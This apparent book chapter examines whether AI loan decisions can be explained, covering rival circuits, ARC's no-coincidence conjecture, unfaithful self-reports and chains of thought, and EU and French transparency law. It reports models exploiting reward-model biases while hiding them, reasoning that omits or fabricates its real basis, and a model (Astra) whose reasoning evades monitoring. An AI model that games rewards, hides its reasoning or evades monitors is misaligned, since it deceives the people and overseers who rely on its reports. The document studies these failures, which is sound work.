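A narrower question, such as whether the model would have approved the same application from another district, has a yes-or-no answer and removes this freedom, provided that someone other than the bank asks it. Bordt and colleagues recommend that an outside examiner test the model on such questions and ignore the bank's explanations, because anyone with enough access to check the explanations can also test the decisions. They admit that researchers still need to establish how much an examiner can learn this way. This approach also does little for an applicant who has no examiner and doesn't know that her district mattered.

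### Many circuits in one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether looking inside a model can settle which explanation is right, using neural networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. A bank might use XOR to flag applicants for whom only one of two credit agencies reports a debt.

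The researchers first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by matching its neurons to logical operations such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations that fitted its neurons' activity, or about 45,500 for the whole network. Finally, they worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose behaviour matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

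Many of these explanations are incompatible. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one agency reports a debt and that they don't both report one. Or it could check whether only the first agency reports a debt, or only the second. The two methods always give the same result, but their intermediate steps are different.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. Even so, the last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

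The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because adding a harmless connection to a circuit produces another circuit. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the smallest circuit, but this did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. More importantly, nobody disputes what each neuron did on a particular run. The experiments show that many parts of the network would each have been enough on their own, but not which parts the complete network relied on.

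*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces much of the problem to *overdetermination*, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same output. Suppose a network contains two equally small pathways that detect heavy debts, and either can trigger a refusal. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single explanation, because the two are the same size. But an engineer can switch off each pathway separately and find that the refusal stands, then switch off both and find that it doesn't. These experiments show that the network has a backup, which neither circuit shows on its own.

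The paper's title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using the standard analysis of the time, found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. Some methods for interpreting networks likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if a researcher may use any translation, however complicated, between a network's activity and an algorithm's steps, then under mild conditions every algorithm matches every network perfectly. Allowing only simple translations avoids this, but may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. A researcher should at least run the same analysis on a randomized network and check that the explanation disappears.

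Toy networks might be unusual, so later studies looked at language models, with mixed results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect several circuits in large models. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some with few parts in common must produce almost the same output. If the decision isn't close, the small difference in output doesn't change it.

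Some of these differences may be harmless. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small language models copying sequences of words that varied in how common they were. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so the tests can pick up such differences. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which considers circuits filed as evidence rather than published as research, found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives are common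 when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. If that holds for loans, borderline refusals, which applicants are most likely to contest, would also have the most rival explanations.

Better methods could reduce the number of rival explanations, but probably not to one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail. "The network checks her debts" and "the network adds three numbers and compares the total with a threshold" may describe the same circuit equally well. The question of which mechanism is the true one therefore has no answer until someone specifies the level of detail and the criteria for choosing between circuits. But the question of whether the refusal would still have happened without a particular group of neurons has an answer, as long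 as it specifies what replaces their activity.

### Patterns that people have no words for

Some critics of explainable AI think that the true explanation of many decisions, unlike the rival explanations discussed so far, does not use ideas that people understand. They compare machine learning with physics. Physicists can't explain to most people why their data show that the Higgs boson exists, because the answer rests on an enormous number of measurements and years of training, but the public accepts that somebody understands it. A model that draws on a customer's entire financial history may be just as complicated, with no single fact that decides the result, and nobody will spend decades becoming an expert on one bank's model.

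One thought experiment concerns a model that examines tissue images for two protein patterns, A and B. Given a random cancerous cell and a random healthy one, A ranks the cancerous cell higher 99 percent of the time and B 98.9 percent. B is dark and ugly, as people expect cancer to be, while A looks normal even to a specialist. The model gives slightly more weight to A. Doctors who found this unreasonable could make it rely more on B, but it would then miss a few more tumours or mistake a few more healthy cells for cancerous ones. On this view, demanding explanations that people find sensible means accepting worse decisions.

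The model in this example seems explainable. An engineer can point to pattern A, show how much it contributed, and show that it predicts cancer slightly better than B. That gives the doctors an explanation, although they don't like it. The critics still have a good argument against changing a model to suit people's expectations, but they don't have an example of a decision that nobody can explain.

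A better example would be a pattern that people couldn't see even when someone pointed at it, such as a faint relationship among 4,000 scattered pixels. To understand why the model relied on it, they would have to learn a new concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can do this, using AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal computations that seemed to go beyond what human players knew, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions, and all four got better at solving them. The researchers conclude that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp".

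This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had four participants, who were among the people in the world best prepared to learn from a chess program. It shows that they could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, not that people could learn all of them. A grandmaster might also learn to find the program's moves without being able to explain why they are good. A loan applicant can't take a course before reading her letter, so she needs the explanation in words she already knows.

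A model can also lack concepts that people have. Bordt and colleagues describe a model that predicts a disease from age and blood pressure when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. Any explanation of the model's output has to mention age. Similarly, if the applicant missed her payments because her employer paid her late, she would mention that first, but it can't appear in an explanation of the ensemble's decision because it was never in the data. The bank could fix this by collecting more information.

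A concept that people lack is a principled limit on explanation only if they could never learn it. Nobody has yet identified a concept in a model and shown that people are unable to learn it. It isn't clear how anyone could show this, since people may fail to learn a concept because it was taught badly. People can often avoid needing the missing concept by asking a narrower question. For example, a doctor can ask whether the diagnosis would change if one corner of the image were hidden, and the answer doesn't require a name for what is there.

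### Whether every regularity has a reason

Some of what models do may have no reason at all, in human terms or any others. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that in mathematics, by contrast, every apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of pi instead of the expected 10, for example, mathematicians would assume that something explained it.

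The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post from an organization that studies how to explain neural networks, turns this idea into a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. Let P(C) be the statement that C never turns an input whose last n bits are all zero into an output whose last n bits are all zero. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and satisfies two conditions:

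- whenever P(C) is true, V outputs 1 for some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, V outputs 1 for no such π.

The advice serves as the explanation, and V checks it. P(C) is the outrageous coincidence. If n is 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have about one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should do so. The probability that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it for some reason that V could check.

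V may accept advice for some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones, which means the advice doesn't have to be a proof. If V were never allowed this mistake, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean that true statements such as "no input does this" always have short, checkable proofs.

The Center cares about this because a trained network also has a very surprising property. It makes far fewer errors than a random network would. The conjecture is about logic circuits, not trained networks, but if it is true, it would support the belief that such behaviour always has a structural explanation. It wouldn't provide a way to find that explanation, and people might not understand the explanation if it were found. The Center doesn't require them to. It wants explanations that computers can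 use, for example to estimate how often a model will do something rare and dangerous. If the conjecture is false, some circuits have the property without any reason that an efficient checker could recognise. The Center says it might then lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research, unless the conjecture failed because of a flaw in its wording.

The conjecture remains open, and researchers disagree about the intuition behind it. A sceptic can argue that some mathematical facts may just be true, with no explanation simpler than checking every case. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that a slightly weaker version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions.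 Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing random circuits with a kind of random neural network whose outputs are nearly independent of each other. This would bring the conjecture closer to the systems that people want to explain. In a later account of its work, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Center describes an agenda that has developed around a newer idea, the Matching Sampling Principle.

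Even if the conjecture is false and some circuits have the property for no reason, a computer can sometimes still find out whether a circuit has it. When n is 10, for example, the computer can try all million inputs.

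## When the system is asked to explain itself

Unlike a scorecard, a language model can answer questions. If the clerk asks the bank's language model why it returned "refuse", it might write that the applicant has missed two payments and has heavy debts. Such an answer, called a *self-report*, takes almost no effort to get, uses ordinary words, and can be as short as the applicant likes. If self-reports were reliable, they would remove many of the obstacles described so far.

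Suppose this one is wrong. The applicant's covering letter mentions a divorce, and the model would have approved the same file without that sentence. The self-report could have left this out for any of three reasons:

- *No access*: the computation that used the divorce left nothing behind that could affect the model's later answer.
- *No training in reporting it*: the information was still there inside the model, but nothing in training had connected it to questions about the model's decisions.
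- *A different answer*: the model could have reported the divorce, but training had made some other answer more likely, such as the reasons loan officers usually give.

The applicant reads the same fluent paragraph whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. If the model has never learned to report the information available inside it, more training could help. If training has favoured a different answer, the bank has to change what training rewards. If the model has no access to the information, asking again won't help, and someone has to change the model or test it from outside.

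### The stockings experiment

Psychologists found a similar problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. The researchers showed 52 people four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

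Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging which cause is plausible, not by observing their own mental processes. Quality, for example, is a more plausible reason than position for choosing a pair of stockings. On this account, self-reports will often be correct, because the real cause of a decision is often the plausible one. A loan officer who refused an applicant because of the applicant's debts would probably say so, even without access to her own reasoning. An accurate self-report is therefore weak evidence that people have access to their own reasoning, unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

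The experiment doesn't prove that people can never explain their choices. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that people might do better if trained to introspect or interrupted during the decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper might be right that the last pair seemed best to her and wrong only about why. The difference matters for loans because the applicant wants to know the cause of the refusal, and a report of the model's state when it refused might not tell her.

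### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing, which maps how a model's internal features influence its output, to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

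When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Both the answer and the method were correct, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used that method.

They also tested whether the table was part of the computation. In a journal citation, the model used the same table entry to predict a publication year of 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

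They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to describe adding in different ways. Training adjusted its parameters until its sums came out right, and separately taught it to imitate the explanations that people write. Nothing required its explanation to match its method. The self-report therefore describes how people add, much as the shoppers described how people choose stockings. This doesn't show whether the model also lacked access to its own method, because even a model with access might have given the schoolbook explanation if that was the only one it had learned.

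In another case, lack of access is a less likely explanation. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in a *reward model*, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and penalized the language model for mentioning those biases. It then did not mention them when asked about its motives. But circuit tracing revealed a feature representing the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations tested. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features for the biases cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent. The information was present and affected the output, but training had discouraged the model from reporting it. A bank could accidentally discourage its model from reporting the reasons for a decision by training it to write letters that never upset customers.

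### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can help cause the decision, because the model processes it when producing the answer. The bank could send the applicant this reasoning instead of asking for an explanation later. But the model may also reach its decision in some other way, with the written reasoning playing little part.

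In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a particular answer, such as a person's suggestion. The cues often changed the models' answers, cutting accuracy by as much as 36 percent, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the cues and gave other grounds for the suggested answers. These were early models, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats the study as the foundation for later tests.

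A bank could run the same kind of test. It would give the model 1,000 loan files, then repeat them with a clerk's note saying "I'd refuse this one". If the note turns 200 approvals into refusals and the model's reasoning mentions the note in 50 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. A few decisions might have changed anyway, because a model's output can vary between runs, so the bank would also need to repeat the files without the note.

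Anthropic ran experiments like this in 2025 on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues report that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, while DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases where reasoning models denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used.

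Reasoning models still seem to do better than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without this training, although it tested only one kind of hint. Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a bank could ask its model whether applicant A is a safer borrower than applicant B, and then, in a separate conversation, whether B is safer than A. If the model answers "yes" both times, citing A's income first and B's savings second, at least one of the explanations must have left something out. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

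*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, which is a fair objection to treating every omission as a failure. If the model weighed the applicant's debts and missed payments, and the clerk's note only decided a close case, then reasoning that lists the debts and payments is true, though incomplete. But the applicant would have got the loan without the note, so the note is the most important thing for her to know.

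For this reason, some researchers also study *monitorability*, roughly how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what matters about the model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors.

Sometimes a model invents the steps it writes down. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It couldn't calculate this cosine, but in the prompt a person claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Circuit tracing showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. When they asked for the square root of 0.64 instead, the model did calculate it, and a wrong suggestion did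 not change the result. Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful can therefore depend on the question.

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by altering it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut off the reasoning of Claude models early, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the bank's model reaches the same decision after an engineer changes "two missed payments" to "none" in its reasoning, that step probably didn't matter. *Lie to Me* concludes from work of this kind that faithfulness depends on the task and the reasoning as well as the model. A bank therefore can't assume that the result of testing its model on arithmetic also holds for loans.

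### Evidence that models have some access

A model's self-report is hard to check when nobody knows the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addresses this problem by inserting a known concept into the model. He records the model's internal activity just before it responds to a request such as "Tell me about oceans" and subtracts its average activity for other words. This leaves a pattern that roughly represents "ocean". He then adds the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detects an injected thought.

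A trial counts as a success only if the model identifies the concept correctly and reports an injected thought before it first uses the word for that concept. Otherwise, the model could write about the sea and then infer from its own text that the concept had been injected. Across 50 concepts, at the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

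In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected what the model wrote, even though the model reported not detecting it. Similarly, a divorce could affect a loan decision even if the system reports that it played no part.

A model's ability to report on itself seems to depend partly on its training. Lindsey found that models trained only to predict text, the first stage of training, did no better than chance once he allowed for false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also finds that the ability comes largely from later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some failures may therefore result from a lack of training in reporting, and better training could reduce them.

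Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the clerk's question, because it concerns an output the model has already given. He inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", as the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to write that. It normally described the word as an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activity before the response, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text. It was also easy to mislead, since it accepted responsibility for a word Lindsey had chosen.

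These experiments show that models have some access to their internal states, but Lindsey stresses that this access is unreliable and that the set-up is artificial. He can verify that a model detected and named a concept, but not the details it often adds about how the thought felt. Naming a concept is also easier than identifying what caused a decision. A model might correctly report that it was representing the applicant's divorce without reporting that the divorce was why she was refused a loan.

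Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how much each factor counts. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice, such as between flats, holidays or loans. Every choice had two options that differed on five attributes. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always preferred the option with the higher score:

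score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it. A character choosing between loans might, for example, give the length of the loan a weight of 70 and the monthly fee a weight of −40.

They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. The researchers used the models' new choices to infer the weights they had learned. They also asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, using separate conversations so the models couldn't work out the answer from their earlier choices.

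The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and those that guided their choices. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Weights and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
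| Random weights, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The researchers trained the models on examples of correct reports for some characters and tested them on others. For comparison, the original models, which had never seen the choices, guessed the weights as an outsider would. Their guesses were almost worthless because the weights were random. The result for random weights is therefore much stronger evidence than a plausible letter from the bank would be. The result for the models' own weights is less conclusive, because common sense about what a character would like could have helped.

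Training brought the correlation between the models' reported and real weights to 0.75, close to the best figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80. But a correlation of 0.75 means that the reported weights account for only about 56 percent of the variation in the real ones, so a report could be good on average but wrong about the one attribute that decided an applicant's case. The weights also describe how a model makes a whole class of choices, so they are closer to a global explanation than to an account of one refusal.

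Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to state the matching weights without introspection. An applicant who gets a correct report doesn't need to care how the model produced it, but a bank does if it wants to know whether the reports will stay correct for decisions nobody has tested.

### What a model can put into words

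A model may have access to only a small part of what goes on inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Anthropic researchers looked for internal representations that a model can put into words. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they found a pattern of activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to output it immediately or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at any moment. The researchers call the part of the model's activity made up of these patterns the *J-space*.

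In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they swapped this for the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then divided the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the part outside. The smaller effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

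Activity outside the J-space also affects what the model does. Anthropic reports that Claude could hold a normal conversation and recall simple facts without the J-space, although it lost more complex kinds of reasoning. If the divorce influenced the refusal only through activity outside the J-space, the model might be unable to report that influence.

However, the right question can sometimes bring information into the J-space. When the researchers asked the model to continue a story, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the active words. When they first asked when the events took place and then showed it the same story, "past" did appear. The model could evidently use the tense without representing its name. A clerk could therefore get a different answer by asking about the divorce before the model reads the file rather than after. But asking first would also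 change the task, and perhaps the decision, so the answer might not explain the original refusal.

The boundary isn't exact, because the method approximates the J-space and finds only concepts that match a single vocabulary item. It can miss something like "recently separated from her husband". The researchers confirmed the main results on two other Claude models, but these came from the same company. The findings are evidence about how current models work, and they don't show that every language model must be unable to report most of its activity.

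### Does logic forbid self-description?

There is a tempting argument that no system could ever describe itself completely, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Kleene's *recursion theorem*, a result from the theory of computation, shows that this is wrong. Let f(x, y) be anything that a computer can calculate from the text of a program x and an input y. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e such that, for every y,

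e(y) = f(e, y).

A program can use its own complete text in any calculation. For any computable function f, there is a program e that takes an input y and calculates f(e, y). To construct e, let s(a) be a program that takes y and runs program a on two inputs, the text of a and y. Let b be a program that takes a and y and calculates f(s(a), y). Now let e be s(b). When e receives y, it runs b on the text of b and y, which gives f(s(b), y). Since s(b) is e, this is f(e, y). The construction avoids an endless regress by using the text of b twice, once as instructions and once as data.

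Suppose f makes a loan decision about application y and then prints x. The theorem gives a program that decides the application and prints its own complete text. It is therefore logically possible for a lending system to describe itself. But the applicant would get a program listing, which for a large model could include ten billion parameters and wouldn't help her understand the decision.

The theorem also shows only that some program with this ability exists, and the bank's language model may not be one. A language model doesn't normally receive its own parameters as input, and they would be far too long for it to read as text. An engineer could solve this access problem by putting the model inside a larger program that stores and analyses the parameters, without changing any of the model's decisions. But it is difficult to analyse the parameters well enough to explain a refusal, which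 is what circuit tracing attempts to do.

A program that has its own source code may still be unable to work out what it will do. Suppose a company sells a checker that is supposed to predict any program's decision on any application. By the recursion theorem, someone could write a lending program that runs the checker on its own source code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker will either be wrong about this program or never give an answer, so no checker can be right about every program.

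This principled limit concerns predicting what every possible program will do. It has little bearing on the refused applicant's question, which is about one decision that a particular model has already made. An engineer who has kept the model and the file can repeat the computation, and can also delete the sentence about the divorce to see whether the decision changes.

A self-report faces a principled limit if it must include a full record of the computation that produced it. Suppose a program runs for T steps and can print at most one symbol per step, so it prints at most T symbols. If recording each step takes at least two symbols, the full record needs at least 2T symbols, and the program can never print all of it. A short description, such as the program's text and its input, may still determine everything that happened, but the reader would have to work out the steps.

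The remaining obstacles to a useful self-report are access, training and length. Length matters least for a narrow question, since the model can report in one word whether the divorce changed the decision. Training is harder because someone has to know the right answer to reward it. Plunkett and colleagues could do this because they had chosen the weight of each factor themselves, but a bank doesn't know in advance how much a divorce counts. If the bank rewards letters that customers find convincing, the model will learn to write convincing letters, whether or not they are true.

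The bank could measure how particular sentences affect the model's decisions by running thousands of files with and without them, and then train the model to report those effects. This would cost money, but the bank could use the trained model on new applications and check only a sample of its reports. The bank would have to be careful about training the chain of thought directly. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider this unsafe for the most advanced models because it could reward deceptive reasoning. They suggest that training models to describe their internal processes might improve the chain of thought without this risk, but they haven't yet tested this.

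None of these obstacles is a principled limit in general. For a fixed model, though, self-reports may never be able to reveal some information, and a bank that has only those reports would never find out. Plunkett and colleagues suggest using self-reports as hypotheses for researchers to investigate. This makes sense for loans too, because testing whether one sentence in a file affected the decision is much easier than guessing which of the hundreds to test.

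### Less readable reasoning in 2026

A newer model's reasoning isn't necessarily easier to use as an explanation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI's testers told it to.

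However, OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that in other evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside apparently unrelated text. The findings concern safety monitoring and don't measure how well Astra would explain a loan refusal. But they undermine the assumption that a more capable model's written reasoning will reveal more about its decisions.

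The design of future models could make the problem worse. Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

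Companies would create this obstacle through their design choices. A bank that relies on the chain of thought to explain its refusals could lose those explanations when its supplier replaces the model, even if the new model makes better decisions. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

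## How transparency law treats the two kinds of excuse

An organization that has not explained a decision usually says that an explanation would cost too much, would reveal a secret, or is impossible. The first two excuses describe practical limits. The third appears to describe a principled limit, but organizations also use it for explanations they have never tried to produce. Legislators and judges in several countries have had to decide the legal consequences of each excuse, mostly without finding out whether it is true.

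### France: no explanation, no automated decision

The strictest rule is French and applies to public bodies, not banks. In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let public bodies make certain decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so officials would not know which rules had produced a decision, and nobody could publish rules the algorithm had not yet made.

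The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld this part of the law because it came with strict conditions. Suppose a public agency uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan for home insulation. The agency must tell a refused applicant that an algorithm made the decision and, if she asks, describe the main features of how it works. She must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal can't rely on the algorithm alone. If she goes to court, the judge can order the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as her health or ethnic origin.

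The judges concluded from these conditions that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot describe how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. The agency must also understand and control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to each applicant "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it handled her case. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. The restriction is the same whether the obstacle is secrecy or impossibility, and neither condition has an exception for cost.

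This does not ban machine learning. The ensemble of 500 trees learned its rules from data, but it stops changing when training ends, and an agency that tests and approves each new version has arguably controlled and validated it. The duty to explain in detail still applies, and reporting that the trees voted 312 to 188 would hardly satisfy it. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed the wording about explaining in detail. Its sponsors wanted to stop officials from automating decisions with algorithms they could not explain, and gave deep learning as an example. The judges used almost the same wording but did not name any technique. Whether a large neural network could ever pass depends on how much detail a court would expect, and the judges did not specify this.

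The rule also covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone. The ban does not apply if an official looks at each result before signing it, even if he spends only 18 seconds on each and the applicant still gets no explanation.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies in the European Union. Its Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble.

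The case that settled the question began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company appealed, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

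In October 2019 Austria's federal administrative court ruled against the company. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had reached the score. After the ruling, the company gave her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligations, so CK had to sue again.

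The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information CK needed: the data about her that the company had processed, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

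CK had good reason to check the explanation, because the information she had received showed that her credit standing was very good, although the phone operator had relied on an assessment that she wasn't creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. The company had apparently not explained the assessment that led to the refusal. This is the problem of faithfulness in a real case, and CK could notice it only because the explanation contradicted the result. If the company had sent her an equally inaccurate account of a bad score, she would have had no reason to suspect anything.

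### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the judges held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. They reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use their other GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and give their view of it, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

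To serve this purpose, the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the customer's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, so a company can disclose everything and still break the law. The complexity of the process doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

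The judges also said that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. For a credit profile like CK's, they said, the Vienna court could decide that it is enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can give for an ensemble as well as for a scorecard.

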